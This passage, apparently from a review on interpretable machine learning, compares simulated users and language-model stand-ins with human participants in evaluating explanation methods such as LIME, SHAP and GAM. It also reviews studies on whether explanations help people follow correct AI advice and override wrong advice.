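- Finding a data bug: decide whether the model's training data contained an error. The researchers created the error by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38.

For forward simulation, they compared the agent's results with people's results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other tasks, they recruited 20 crowd workers per condition, who answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions. In the table, Anchors is a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule, and GAM is a generalised additive model, whose own terms serve as the explanation.

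| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
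| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Data bug | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Data bug | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Data bug | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent identified the explanations that helped people most in each task. LIME was by far the best for counterfactual reasoning, but people using it to find the data bug did no better than guessing. SHAP had the opposite pattern. A plot of SHAP scores against age can show something odd at exactly 38, whereas LIME probably blurs it by fitting a range of ages at once. So a method's success in one task is weak evidence that it will help with another.

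Small differences between explanations in the agent's accuracy didn't carry over to people. In counterfactual reasoning, the agent was most accurate with SHAP, followed by GAM and then no explanation. People's average scores were in the reverse order, though the differences between their scores weren't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn against using the agent's accuracy to predict people's accuracy, and recommend SimEvals for deciding which explanations to test in a human study.

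### When a simulation gets the order right

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which a simulation must rank two explanations as people would. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the simulation overestimates it. The order is right whenever

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

A simulation can therefore greatly overestimate people's accuracy and still be useful for comparing two conditions, as long as it overestimates both by about the same amount. In the SimEvals results for forward simulation, the agent overestimated people's accuracy by 18.1 points with LIME and by 18.0 points without an explanation. These errors differ by 0.1 points, while the two human scores differ by 11.2, so the agent ranked the conditions correctly. In counterfactual reasoning, it overestimated by 23.5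 points with SHAP and by 11.7 without an explanation. That difference of 11.8 points is larger than the 7.2 points between the human scores, and the agent ranked the conditions wrongly.

Checking this condition requires human results, but the condition suggests that simulations are most likely to fail when two explanations help people about equally, or when one is much harder for people to use than for an algorithm.

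Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models as stand-ins for participants in five published studies of explanations. On average, the models' rankings of the explanations had a rank correlation of 0.65 with people's. Chance could explain some of this agreement, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three items has a 50% chance of a correlation of 0.5 or higher with people's ranking. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to supplement human studies, not replace them.

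### How people read feature scores

Research on how people reason gives some support to the 2016 rule for LIME users. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output from feature scores, using data with five features. All the students who saw signed scores used much the same strategy. They added up the evidence for each label and chose the label with the larger total, which is close to what the simulated user does.

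The students were less exact. They often looked only at the longest bars, and one just counted how many bars favoured each label. When the scores showed only size, not direction, some students ignored the features' values, and one stopped relying on the scores because they seemed to lead to wrong answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a computer model with limited memory and attention. It matched people's decisions better than ordinary machine-learning models used as stand-ins for people.

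Simulations can also help identify why an explanation works. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) generated explanations with chosen properties instead of comparing methods such as LIME and SHAP. Some explanations were as faithful as possible, some were sparse (few non-zero scores), and some were robust (similar inputs got similar explanations). The simulated user was a small decision tree trained on ten examples. The simulations predicted that people would need faithful explanations to tell whether a model had used a forbidden feature, but robust ones to answer "what if" questions.

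A robust explanation can be better for "what if" questions because these can involve large changes to the input. Suppose a medical risk score generally rises with some measurement but falls in places. Where the score is falling, an explanation faithful to the immediate surroundings gives the measurement a negative weight, so a user would wrongly predict that a large increase in the measurement lowers the risk score.

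Nofshin and colleagues tested the simulation's predictions by asking people to diagnose imaginary aliens, a task for which nobody had prior knowledge. Only 156 of the 287 recruits passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten per condition. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven of these appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half, and none was reversed. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed real differences. The better-scoring half had worked out how to use the explanations, so their results are weak evidence about typical users.

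The forbidden-feature task is the closest to the 2016 test of untrustworthy words, and on this task faithful explanations were clearly best for people too. People beat the simulated user because they learned that any nonzero score meant the model had used the feature, while the decision tree set its threshold too high and missed small effects. A simulated user's score therefore isn't always an upper limit on what people can do.

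Many people fail even with a perfect explanation, though. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each curve. The simulated AI assigned one class if the relevant region contained a peak and the other if it contained a valley. The researchers shifted the highlighting so that it overlapped the relevant region by a set amount.

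| Overlap with the relevant region | Average accuracy (50% is chance) | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

When the highlighting was fully correct, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the peaks and valleys as the pattern. A simulated user programmed to check the highlighted region for a peak or a valley would have done well every time, hiding the difficulty many participants had.

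People's ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable. At 55% overlap, accuracy was barely above guessing, but more than a third of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The results were inconclusive on whether the drop from 100% to 85% overlap matters, so it is unclear whether people would notice a modest improvement in faithfulness. The study also had no group without explanations, and Baer and colleagues built the highlighting artificially instead of using LIME or SHAP.

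### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Explanations are supposed to help people accept a model's correct predictions and override its wrong ones. Reported trust doesn't measure whether they do either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations improved decisions overall, but there is no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad. Decisions can also improve because people become more willing to accept advice that is usually right.

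Other studies found similar or worse effects. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and others with over 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI but not accuracy. People who saw only the AI's predictions already relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found explanations based on features or rules often add nothing beyond the prediction alone.

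*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, found more favourable results. Written reasons combined with highlighted text improved accuracy modestly. But in most conditions, people working with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone, and novices relied on it too much when it was wrong.

Explanations can draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing an AI's advice on shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan. They accepted about as much advice as they did without explanations and were no more confident, although they said they liked the explanations.

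These explanations were mostly in words, and direct tests of LIME against no explanation are less common. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. LIME's highlighting reliably improved their accuracy, but so did highlighting random words. Some of LIME's benefit may therefore not depend on which words it chose. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or take the system more seriously. The 2016 simulated user couldn't have shown this effect, because it responds only to the words and weights in an explanation.

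Kenny and colleagues also describe a study by Valerie Chen and others in which people judged census records with an AI's help. Those who saw its advice with feature scores were less accurate than people who had no AI advice, while those who saw similar examples were more accurate. But on short biographies, people who saw feature scores did better than those who had no advice.

### What only people can show

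A simulated user is most useful for ruling explanations out. If an agent can't answer a question after a thousand practice examples with an explanation, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answer in a usable form, and people are unlikely to find it there. They could still succeed by using knowledge the agent lacks, as a doctor might, but then the explanation wouldn't be the reason they succeeded. Screening saves money because human studies need many participants to detect small effects. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct overrides from 40.0% to 37.7% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7,000 independent judgements in each condition.

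Passing a simulation shows only that a user could succeed by reading the explanation in the right way. A study with people is needed to test whether they read it that way, recognise a bad feature and reject the model because of it, and whether the explanation makes them accept more wrong predictions. The study needs a comparison group that sees the predictions without explanations. It also needs both sound and faulty models, or both right and wrong predictions, to distinguish good judgement from general suspicion.
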